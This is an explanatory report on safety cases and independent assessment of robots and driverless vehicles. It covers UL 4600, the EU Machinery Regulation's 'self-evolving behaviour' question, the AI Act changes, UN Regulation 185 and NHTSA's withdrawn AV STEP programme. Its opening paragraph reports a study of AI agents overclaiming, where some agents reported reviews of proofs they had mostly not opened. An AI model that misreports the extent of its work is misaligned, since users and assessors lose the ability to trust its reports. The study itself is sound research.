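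The researchers trained software to predict such scores, and it reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84. But they trained it on challenges where the two reviewers agreed, so it may have learned to reproduce the easy judgements. Predicting what reviewers would say also doesn't show whether a challenge is right.

Researchers have tested newer models on material with known defects, although not on safety cases. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what AI agents told the user with what they had opened. In one task, 240 proofs contained three planted errors in total. In the paper's illustrative runs, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and found no errors, Claude Opus 5 opened 87 and found two, and GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 and found all three. These runs can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose them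 to illustrate different kinds of report and favoured runs with low coverage.

An assessor who uses a model should therefore keep the log of which files the model opened. With access to the test records, even a simple program could have found the robot's shared blind spot by comparing two lists, but someone would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-million limit is strict enough.

### Do safety cases make companies think, or help them persuade?

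Supporters argue that a safety case suits new machines because it doesn't require anyone to know the right design in advance. It also puts the company's reasoning in writing, where others can challenge it. In the delivery robot example, the assessor could check the multiplication because the safety case showed it, whereas a certificate reading "detection tested, 20,000 approaches" would have hidden it.

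The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case essentially a paperwork exercise that "missed the key dangers". He also blamed QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for failing to check the work properly before supporting its approval.

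Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more general criticism. According to Hawkins's summary, she argues that a team trying to show its system is safe tends to collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. This confirmation bias gets worse when the team writes the safety case after finishing the design, because any serious flaw is by then expensive to fix. The robot company's engineers could have overlooked evidence without being dishonest, since their figure was ten times better than their target and they had no reason to keep looking.

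Hawkins accepts much of this but blames the way companies use safety cases. He proposes that developers write down possible challenges to every claim as they build the argument, and answer each one before going further. They may rebut the challenge, change the design, justify their confidence, add a rule for operators or monitor for the problem in service. His method keeps the answered challenges on file for reviewers. The method is sensible, but he demonstrates it only on a simplified insulin pump, and a team under pressure can choose easy challenges just as it can choose easy claims. Haddon-Cave also gives safety cases some support, concluding that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod.

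Critics also object that the company chooses its own safety criterion. If each robot in a fleet of 500 meets an approaching car 40 times a day, the robot's limit of once in a million encounters still allows one of them to drive out in front of a car every 50 days. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) criticizes the car industry's usual criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk, as meaning little more than that a vehicle isn't dangerous enough to recall. He compares it to calling food acceptable because it isn't poisonous.

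Waymo researchers Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues respond in *Building a credible case for safety* that a credible case must justify the company's criteria as well as show that the company meets them. The justification helps if an outsider can read it and reject it. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, was asked in October 2025 whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case, and replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* (2025) that he didn't know.

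The prompts in UL 4600 partly answer the critics. They make it harder to overlook a hazard by accident, because a company has to consider topics it didn't choose. But they can't supply the right limit for acceptable risk, and they are less effective for machines that their writers didn't have in mind.

The other answer is independent assessment, but the assessor can be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. A company that conforms to the standard receives no special certificate and doesn't have to tell anyone that it conforms. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which a principal contributor to the standard last updated in 2021, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The second edition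 of the standard, published in 2022, revised the requirements on external and independent assessment, according to UL. An audit limited to completeness and traceability could easily pass the delivery robot's safety case, because both miss rates can be traced to genuine test records and the error is in multiplying them.

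## Outside assessment of robots under product law

UL 4600 lets a company assess its own safety case, and product law gives most robot makers similar freedom. In the EU, a maker can usually sell a robot after checking the robot itself and signing a declaration that it meets the legal requirements. The law requires an outside body to examine only a few kinds of machine, and experts disagree about whether robots that rely on trained neural networks are among them.

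The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which engineers call the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Robots that reach the market under the old directive before then can stay on sale. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives the start date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

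The regulation excludes cars, trucks and many household appliances. According to its preamble, it covers road vehicles that have no specific EU law, but not the risks of driving on public roads. For a delivery robot that crosses streets, it would therefore cover the risk of a hand getting trapped in the lid but probably not the risk of a collision with a car.

### Three routes to a CE mark

The CE mark on a robot is the maker's statement that the robot meets EU requirements. The preamble's reason for leaving the assessment to makers is that they know the design and production process best. Makers do have that knowledge, but they also have the most to gain if the robot passes.

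Annex I of the regulation contains two lists of riskier products. For a machine on neither list, the maker uses a procedure called internal production control. The maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, keeps production consistent with that file, signs the declaration and affixes the mark. It must keep the file for at least ten years, but outsiders see it only if an authority asks. Neither list includes industrial arms, mobile robots or humanoids as such, so internal production control is the normal procedure for robots.

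Part B of the annex lists products such as circular saws and metal presses. It also includes devices that detect people and logic units that carry out safety functions, both of which robots use. Makers of Part B products may declare conformity themselves if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to the product and cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise they need a notified body.

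Part A has six categories, and these always need a notified body:

- removable mechanical transmission devices, such as the shaft that carries power from a tractor to a mower
- guards for those devices
- lifts for servicing vehicles
- portable impact tools that use explosive cartridges, such as some nail guns
- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches"
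- machines with a built-in system of that kind that performs a safety function, although the outside assessment covers only that system

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one of four other conditions. These are a lack of harmonised standards, repeated serious accidents, repeated misuse of the standards, and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Machine learning plausibly meets the first and last of these.

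If a notified body takes part, its identification number follows the CE mark. If there is no number, no notified body assessed the robot under this regulation. A number does not prove that the whole robot was assessed, because the body may have examined only a built-in learning system and not the arm, the wheels or the brakes.

### How a standard creates a presumption

The regulation's requirements are broad. For example, a fault in a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation, but the regulation sets no failure rate. Harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the Commission, provide the details. They take legal effect when the Official Journal publishes their references. If a robot meets such a standard, authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

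Suppose the Official Journal lists a standard that requires performance level d for a protective stop. A maker that reaches level d doesn't have to argue that this is reliable enough. A competitor may use a different method, but its technical file must describe that method and show that it satisfies the law.

The presumption doesn't cover hazards outside the standard. An authority can still order a withdrawal or recall if a robot complies with every requirement but presents a risk. Products in Part A still need a notified body, although following a standard makes that body's job easier.

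### What the notified body does

Imagine a warehouse robot with a neural network that needs outside assessment. Its maker can choose from three procedures.

In EU type-examination, the maker applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not sent the same application to another. This stops the maker from running several assessments at once and keeping the most favourable result, though it still chooses the body. The maker supplies the technical file and a sample robot. The notified body reviews the design, checks that the sample matches the file, and tests whether the maker has applied the harmonised standards correctly. Where the maker has used its own solution instead, the body tests whether it meets the legal requirement. The body then either issues a certificate for up to five years or refuses and gives detailed reasons.

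The maker needs further approval for any change that may affect conformity, so a retrained network would normally go back to the notified body. But the maker alone is responsible for making sure that the robots it produces match the approved sample, and the procedure includes no outside visits to the production line. A maker could ship different software without being noticed, much as PIP did with its industrial silicone.

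In full quality assurance, the notified body approves the maker's system for designing, building and testing its products. At least one member of the audit team must have experience assessing the technology concerned. The team visits the maker's premises and reviews the technical file for one model in each product category. After approval, the notified body audits the maker periodically. It may also visit unannounced and test products, though such visits are optional under the regulation and mandatory under the EU rules for surgical robots.

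A maker with an approved quality system must tell the notified body about planned changes to that system, but does not have to submit every product change for approval. A company that retrains its network every week will probably prefer this procedure, and outsiders may then never examine most versions of it.

Unit verification suits a one-off machine, such as a custom robot cell. A notified body examines and tests the machine the customer will receive. If no harmonised standard exists, the body decides which tests to use. This gives the most direct evidence about an individual robot, but repeating it for every robot in a fleet of thousands would be far too expensive.

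### Does a frozen network evolve?

Makers typically train a person detector on labelled images before sale, then fix its internal settings so that the copy in each robot learns nothing more. Engineers call such a network frozen. Whether Part A covers a frozen network depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation doesn't define.

On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it can change after the sale. Much of the text supports this reading. The preamble describes machines that can learn new actions, the section on risk assessment covers hazards that arise over a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and the rules on control systems mention the machine's learning phase. The drafting history also supports it, since the Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems ensuring safety functions without requiring them to be self-evolving.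 Lawmakers could have kept such wording if they had wanted to cover every trained network.

Intertek (2025) defends the broad reading, under which a network that learned before the sale counts even if it is now frozen. It argues that the unpredictability comes from the learning process, whenever the learning took place. A frozen network can respond to patterns that nobody programmed it to recognise. Intertek accepts that most machine learning systems in use are static, so its reading would bring most learned safety functions into Part A. Intertek is a testing company and would gain business from that outcome. It also doesn't identify the experts whose interpretations it cites.

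The purpose of Part A supports the broad reading better than Intertek's wording argument does. Missing standards and uncertain risk assessment are also problems for a frozen detector, since nobody can list in advance every posture in which it will miss a person. But a frozen network applies the same calculation throughout its use, and responding to new inputs doesn't mean that it evolves, since a laser scanner also responds to new obstacles. The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, even though it leaves a real safety problem to the manufacturer's own judgement.

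Official guidance has not settled the dispute. The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and its expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. These chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration, and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group had not fully agreed on its drafts about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, which could take years.

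Makers have to choose a reading before then. A company that relies on the narrow reading and turns out to be wrong will have sold robots without a compulsory assessment, and authorities could order it to withdraw them. A company can't request a type-examination just to be safe, because the regulation prescribes internal production control for machines outside both lists. It would first have to find a notified body that accepts the broad reading. It could buy a voluntary certificate instead, but that would not replace a compulsory one.

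### Three robots under both readings

| Robot | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a fixed program | Maker's declaration | Maker's declaration |
| Mobile robot with a built-in, frozen person detector that triggers its stop | Maker's declaration | Notified body assesses the detector |
| Humanoid that learns on the job | Notified body, if a safety function keeps learning | Notified body, if any learned system performs a safety function |

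The arm is easy to assess because its safety functions don't use machine learning. Whoever builds the arm into a finished installation signs the declaration for the whole installation. If the installation has a light curtain, the curtain's maker must meet the Part B requirements separately.

For the mobile robot, whether a notified body is needed can depend on who sells the detector. Part B covers people-detection devices that a supplier puts on the market separately. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation, so a supplier of a neural detector would probably need a notified body even on the narrow reading. If the robot's maker builds an identical detector into its own machine, Part B doesn't apply, and the narrow reading lets the maker assess it alone. This difference is hard to justify on safety grounds,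 since the detector would miss the same people either way.

The maker can also avoid the dispute by changing the design. If a conventional laser scanner triggers the stop and the network only plans efficient routes, the network performs no safety function, and both readings allow the maker's declaration. This gives makers a useful incentive to keep safety functions separate from AI, although some robots need the network to recognise people.

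Whether the humanoid falls under Part A depends on which of its skills continue to change. It would if it kept learning how close it may come to people, but learning a quicker way to fold boxes wouldn't by itself bring it into Part A if separate, fixed controls handle its safety. Balance is a harder case because the protective stop depends on the balancing software. If that software keeps learning, a notified body would likely have to assess the robot under both readings.

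To certify a humanoid that keeps learning, a notified body would have to assess behaviour that will soon change. The regulation bars machines from changing their own settings or rules where this could create a hazard, including while they learn. The body would probably have to approve limits on what the humanoid can learn and test whether they hold.

Customers can also become subject to these rules by modifying a robot. Suppose a warehouse retrains its robot's detector in a way the maker didn't foresee, and this creates a danger that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety controls. The regulation calls this a substantial modification, so the warehouse takes on the maker's legal duties for the modified robot and must carry out the appropriate assessment.

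### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as training data, human oversight and robustness. For some robots, these requirements would have applied alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026.

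The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to robots. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until harmonised standards or Commission specifications for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can gain a presumption of conformity by using those under the AI Act.

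The change was contentious. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, notes that the machinery amendment appeared at short notice. The European Parliament adopted the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, possibly more than 18 months later, robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation without most of the AI Act's detail. This gap would exist even without the move to Section B, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already requires robots with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, to let people correct them at all times, and to be able to record their safety decisions.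 But these rules also use the disputed phrase "self-evolving behaviour", so a frozen detector may fall outside them.

The dispute also affects which robots will face the new AI requirements. Under the AI Act's original test, AI is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component and product law requires an outside assessment. The narrow reading would therefore exempt a built-in detector that no longer learns from both notified-body assessment and the high-risk requirements. *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, from the IoT M2M Council, an industry group, likewise treats self-evolving systems as central to the new arrangement.

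Where product law lets makers assess their own products against harmonised standards, including high-risk AI doesn't by itself make an outside assessment compulsory, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. EUROGIP says the Omnibus is meant to reorganise obligations rather than eliminate them, but adds that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

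### The United States and China

No US federal agency approves industrial robots before they go on sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, who must meet the General Duty Clause, guard dangerous machinery, and prevent machines from starting during maintenance. OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots, and its inspectors may not see a robot until after a complaint or an accident.

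Electrical safety is the main exception. OSHA's rules require approval for most electrical equipment in workplaces, and employers usually rely on certification by a nationally recognised testing laboratory. OSHA recognises these private firms, such as UL Solutions and Intertek, for particular test standards. Custom-made equipment can be approved on the basis of its maker's own test data. An outside laboratory may therefore examine a robot's wiring for shock and fire risks while nobody outside the company examines how it detects people.

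An ordinary robot arm can reach a factory without outside assessment in both the EU and the United States. But the EU requires the maker to compile a technical file and take legal responsibility for conformity, whereas OSHA places duties on the employer, who usually knows much less about the design.

China's voluntary certification scheme for robots, CR, combines laboratory tests with factory inspections. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, announced in 2025 that its A2 humanoid had CR certification, the European CE mark and approval from the US Federal Communications Commission. The US approval concerns radio emissions, and a CE mark can rest on the maker's own declaration, so neither necessarily involves an outside safety assessment. China's new national humanoid standards will give certifiers more specific criteria from April 2027.

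### The suit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, as Ngo reported in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture* (2025). He alleges that he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

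Gruendel says that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct written complaints, according to OODAloop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower who warned that startup’s robots could fracture*. He also alleges that the company put rapid commercialisation ahead of essential safeguards, according to DigiconAsia's *AI startup sued by whistleblower for alleged unsafe humanoid robots* (2025). An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports his claim that Figure changed a safety plan after he had presented it to two prospective investors, who then invested in the company.

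Figure denies the allegations. It told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his claims in court. The complaint gives one side's account and is not evidence that the robots are unsafe.

As an employee, Gruendel could examine the robots closely, but he depended on the company for his job. US law didn't require the company to have an outside body check his warning before putting the robots to work. EU law might not have required this either, depending on how the robots' safety functions worked, although an authority could have demanded the technical file. The court may decide why Gruendel lost his job without establishing how hard the robots can hit someone, which an independent laboratory could measure with a force sensor.

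## Outside assessment of driverless vehicles under vehicle law

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in Germany, a government authority has to approve it. In the United States, carmakers certify their own models and can then sell them. Governments designed both systems for brakes, lights and seat belts, and are now trying to adapt them to driverless cars.

### Type approval and self-certification

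Germany's system is called type approval. The maker presents a vehicle type to an approval authority, and a technical service, often a company such as TÜV SÜD, tests the vehicle and reviews the documents. The authority then decides whether to approve the type, and every vehicle built as that type must match it. Many countries outside the EU use this system under a UN agreement of 1958, and they generally accept one another's approvals. The maker can usually choose the authority and the technical service, and it pays for the work, which gives it some of the leverage that tends to make auditors lenient, although it still can't sell the car without an approval.

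An American carmaker certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set testable requirements such as a maximum stopping distance. NHTSA doesn't check compliance before the sale. It buys some vehicles from dealers and tests them, and it can order a recall if a vehicle fails.

Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes. But no federal standard covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives, so the maker has no driving performance to certify and NHTSA has no standard to test it against. A vehicle that meets the existing standards can generally carry an ADS without the agency's approval, as NHTSA explained in its 2025 proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*.

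A company's certificate can be doubtful even for ordinary equipment. Zoox, a driverless taxi company owned by Amazon, certified that its vehicle, which lacks traditional driving controls, met the federal standards. NHTSA began investigating the certification in 2022 and closed the case in 2025, when it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the standards, according to Just Auto.

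### Two UN rules adopted on the same day

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two closely related rules for driverless vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, and lets each country decide how to enforce it. The drafting took roughly ten years, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The United States, China, Japan and Europe all voted in favour.

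Neither rule binds a manufacturer yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027, though individual countries can decline to apply it from that date. The Global Technical Regulation has no such date because each country has to put it into its own law. Countries that voted for it must begin that process, but they can end it without adopting a binding rule.

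Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The vehicle must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. No single test can measure this, so the rules rely heavily on the maker's safety management system (SMS), its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service.

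### How an authority would assess a driverless taxi

A company applying for approval of a driverless taxi under Regulation No. 185 has to set up the SMS, write the safety case and run the tests. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then examines all three.

In the SMS audit, an auditor might pick ten passenger complaints and follow each one from the call centre to the engineers to see whether anyone investigated it. For the safety case, the assessor checks whether the evidence supports the claims, as with the delivery robot's radar and camera.

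Much of that evidence will come from simulation, because no company can stage a million near-collisions with pedestrians. The company must therefore show that its test tools are credible, and the assessor checks its reasoning. Suppose the simulator predicts that the taxi will stop 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus, but on a test track the real taxi stops 0.9 metres short of a dummy. The simulator overestimated the gap by 0.6 metres, so a simulated stop with half a metre to spare might be a collision in reality. The company can correct the simulator or stop counting such close stops as passes.

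The authority or technical service also carries out confirmatory tests on the vehicle. There are far too few tests to establish how safe the vehicle is, but they show whether it behaves as described in the safety case. If it fails a manoeuvre that the company had reported as easy, the assessor has reason to doubt the rest of the file.

Once the taxi is in service, the company must monitor it and report safety problems to the authority. Waiting for crashes would delay the discovery of problems, so the European Commission has been looking for earlier warning signs. It tested several on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. However, these records come from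 human drivers, and a driverless fleet may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

### Relying on another country's authority

If one country approves the taxi, other countries that apply Regulation No. 185 are expected to accept the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities would also cover those that only receive foreign approvals. The British representative said it would cover only the authority granting the approval, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Accepting foreign approvals avoids repeating an expensive review in dozens of countries. But passengers in one country may depend on the skill of officials in another, and the maker may have chosen those officials.

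Consistent assessments would reduce this problem. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply both rules in the same way. In October, the European Commission proposed harmonising the provisions on SMS audits and requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A new series of workshops, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, will discuss how the rules work in practice. The TÜV Association and OICA, the carmakers' international body, share the role of secretary. Both groups bring practical knowledge but have a commercial interest in what assessors have to do.

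Japan raised a harder problem in October about "end-to-end" systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector for an assessor to examine. Japan's paper warns that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposes that countries list the problems, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. In the meantime, assessors will have to rely more on how the whole vehicle behaves.

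### The assessment that NHTSA proposed

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, the fullest American design for independent assessment. The programme would have been voluntary and open to vehicle makers, fleet operators, and companies that develop or integrate automated driving systems. NHTSA acknowledged that the data and methods needed for a performance standard did not yet exist. It wanted the programme to collect some of that information and give the public a better view of the industry in the meantime.

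A company applying to join would have needed an independent third party to assess its conformity with industry standards, its safety case and SMS, and some of its policies. The programme had one level for vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene and another for vehicles without one. At the first level, the safety case could have relied on that person to handle a cyclist whom the ADS might miss, but at the second it would have needed evidence that the ADS could handle the cyclist alone.

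NHTSA didn't specify which industry standards the company had to meet. The assessor would have identified the relevant ones, decided whether the company conformed fully, partly or not at all, and considered its reasons for any departures. The assessor would also have judged whether the company's overall approach was responsible, which would have guarded against a company meeting several easy standards while ignoring an important one. An earlier assessment could have counted if the new assessor verified its approach and results and confirmed that it still applied.

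The assessor would have had to analyse nine aspects of the safety case. The questions in the table are examples for the driverless taxi.

| Aspect of the safety case | A question about the taxi |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Has the company considered a child hidden behind a parked van? |
| Managing risks | Does the taxi slow down enough when it passes the van? |
| Changes over time | Who checks that a software update hasn't made the taxi worse? |
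| Safety performance indicators | How many near-collisions a week would prompt an investigation? |
| Traffic law | How does the company learn that a city has changed its rules near schools? |
| Fallback and remote assistance | What happens if the taxi asks for help and loses its connection? |
| Human factors | Could a remote worker miss an alert at the end of a long shift? |
| Crash avoidance | Did the tests include wheelchair users at night and in rain? |
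| Test tools | Does simulated rain affect the sensors in the way real rain does? |

The required review of the SMS had eight elements:

- Leaders support safety in practice, for example by rewarding staff who report problems early.
- The people responsible for safety have enough resources and authority, and are accountable for the results. This could include the length of their shifts and how many vehicles each of them oversees.
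- The company encourages staff and the public to report safety concerns, and investigates them promptly.
- It can monitor the location and condition of every vehicle.
- It monitors its safety performance indicators.
- It can respond to an incident and clear a disabled vehicle from the road. The assessor would have had to estimate how long this takes.
- It has a plan for deciding quickly whether to restrict or pause operations in an emergency.
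- The companies involved coordinate software updates, maintenance and safety data.

The remaining topics were the company's dealings with local communities, its staff training, and whether the vehicles could record the data that the programme required. On community dealings, an assessor might have asked whether the local fire service knew how to move a stalled taxi.

These lists are more specific than most audit requirements, and some items would be easy to check. For example, an assessor could ask the company to respond as if a taxi had stalled on a bridge, and time the response. Other items depend on judgement. NHTSA set no pass mark for a positive safety culture, and two good assessors could well disagree about whether a company has one.

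### What the assessor would have told NHTSA

The assessor's summary report had to give each finding and its basis. It also had to describe the material the assessor reviewed, the methods used to look for gaps and faulty reasoning, and every recommendation to the company. The company would then have explained to NHTSA what it did about each recommendation, or why it did nothing.

The report also had to define the conditions under which its conclusions were valid. If the assessor had reviewed a taxi service limited to streets below 60 km/h, for example, NHTSA could see that the assessment did not cover a move onto motorways.

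The report also had to state any restriction on the assessor's access. Otherwise, an honest but incomplete assessment could look the same as a thorough one. If the company let the assessor read its crash reports but withheld the vehicle recordings behind them, NHTSA could see this in the report and ask the company for the recordings.

The company also had to disclose any other independent assessments it had started on the same subjects, including those it had replaced or ended early. NHTSA wanted to detect "forum shopping", in which a company tries several assessors and submits the most favourable result. It did not propose to reject such applications automatically, because there can be good reasons to replace an assessor. Similar disclosure of abandoned audits might have prompted questions about Vale's change of auditor before the Brumadinho collapse.

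NHTSA would have rejected an assessment in three situations:

- A party with a financial interest in the application owned, operated or controlled the assessor, directly or indirectly.
- The assessor had an ownership or financial interest in a party to the application. Very small or well-diversified holdings would not have counted.
- The assessor's fee depended in any way on the result of the assessment or the application.

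The company's own internal audit department could not have done the assessment, however independent it was of the engineers. An assessor who had helped design the product or develop the project could have done it, but only after disclosing that involvement so that NHTSA could take it into account. An assessor would probably have had to disclose work like Edge Case Research's on Gatik's safety strategy.

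A company could still have chosen and paid its assessor, so NHTSA's main protection against lenient assessors was its own review. The agency treated the assessment as useful evidence that would not by itself decide admission.

The programme's conditions would also have let NHTSA talk to the assessor without restriction. The agency expected to hold introductory meetings with assessors early in its review. Unrestricted access could have been the most valuable rule, because confidentiality clauses often stop auditors from discussing a client with anyone. For example, if a cautious assessor wrote that the evidence on night driving was "limited", an official could ask how limited and might learn that it came from two nights in one car park.

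### Objections from both sides

Carmakers thought AV STEP would require too much. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most companies selling vehicles in the United States, expected the reporting burden to outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. It doubted that independent bodies could do the assessment and asked what would make an assessor acceptable. It wanted manufacturers to certify their own safety cases, as they certify their vehicles under the federal standards.

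Few people have the skills to assess these vehicles, so the doubt about assessors is reasonable. But self-certification works better for a stopping distance, which NHTSA can measure after the sale, than for an argument open to interpretation. The Alliance seems to have seen part of this problem, since it wanted the programme to lead to an objective standard that makers could certify against. It also praised the UN rules then being drafted, even though the type-approval version puts an outside authority in charge of the assessment.

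Unions and safety groups thought the proposal required too little. The National Safety Council wanted participation to be mandatory, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Transportation Trades Department, a group of 37 unions, argued that the public would take admission to the programme as an endorsement of a vehicle's safety, whatever NHTSA said. City officials wanted to help review exemptions, according to NACTO's *Cities Deserve a Say in AV STEP Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

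The unions' best point was that NHTSA proposed no way to decertify an assessor who approved a poor safety case. In *NHTSA’s Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department compared assessors with the doctors who examine aviation workers for the FAA, which can decertify a doctor who clears people it later finds unfit. NHTSA could have suspended or expelled the company, but the assessor would have been free to work for the next applicant. A public register of assessors, from which NHTSA could remove names, would have fixed much of this.

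### The withdrawal

NHTSA withdrew its AV STEP proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the United States voted for a global rule based on safety cases and safety management. The agency had wanted the programme to give it oversight of a large share of driverless operations, but comments on the proposal suggested that few companies would join. According to Crowell & Moring, it also cited concerns about the independent assessor, which it had considered essential, and disagreement over how the programme would fit with state and local rules. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that newer measures, including wider exemptions, served the agency's objectives better.

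The prediction of low participation was probably right. A company whose vehicle meets the existing standards can already put it on the road, so joining AV STEP would have meant extra work in return for some public credit. The program would mainly have benefited companies that needed an exemption. But in April and June 2025, after proposing AV STEP, NHTSA made exemptions easier to get outside the program, which removed much of the remaining reason to join.

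Low participation is an argument against a voluntary programme, but it equally supports making the programme mandatory, as the safety council wanted. It is weak evidence of how good the assessments would have been, which nobody has tested because no company ever went through one.

### The Zoox exemption

NHTSA still examines vehicles that need an exemption. On 31 July 2026, it allowed Zoox to deploy its driverless taxi commercially although the vehicle doesn't meet parts of eight federal standards. These standards cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glass and occupant protection. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026) and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, Smart Cities Dive reports. Zoox also has to satisfy state regulators before it can charge for rides in Nevada and California.

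The legal basis was that Zoox's vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems perform better than the standards require, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system "will operate appropriately" (Aletihad, 2026). It is much easier to show that a driverless taxi doesn't need a wiper than to show that it can drive.

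NHTSA uses what it calls operational authorisations to regulate how exempted vehicles drive. In the past, any conditions it set were fixed for the vehicle's whole life. Now the exemption makes the vehicle subject to continuing oversight, and a separate authorisation sets the current operating conditions. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how a small, slow service in one area could expand as the technology improves. The agency can also change the conditions if safety problems arise. Zoox must report crashes and cases where a taxi stops inappropriately on the road, and Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption over major safety issues.

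This arrangement suits frequently changing software better than a five-year certificate does. The reviewer is also NHTSA, a government agency that Zoox can't replace. But NHTSA has to find the expertise itself, whereas under AV STEP it would have started from an outside specialist's report.

The larger weakness is that federal review before deployment depends more on a vehicle's equipment than on its driving. A driverless taxi that keeps an ordinary car's steering wheel and pedals may need no exemption. NHTSA then has no application to review and no operating conditions to set, even if the car drives worse than Zoox's.

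NHTSA's exemption review may soon cover even fewer vehicles. The agency is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver. Its proposal for brakes, for example, would drop the required pedal in vehicles without manual controls but keep the same stopping distances. NHTSA says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once this work is complete. The changes make sense for pedals and wipers, but they would also remove the agency's reason for examining vehicles like Zoox's before they reach the road.

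### A driving standard or a safety case

NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it would start work on performance requirements for driving systems. It expects these to become one or more federal safety standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. Manufacturers would then certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA could check some of them after they were sold.

An objective standard could require a car to stop for a pedestrian dummy at a given speed, and anyone with a track could repeat the test. Writing an objective standard for safety cases would be difficult because reviewing them takes judgement. The legal requirement for objectivity may therefore push the United States towards tests of particular manoeuvres, while countries using Regulation No. 185 rely more on reviewing the company's argument. Tests are harder for a company to pass by persuasion, but they cover only situations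 chosen in advance.

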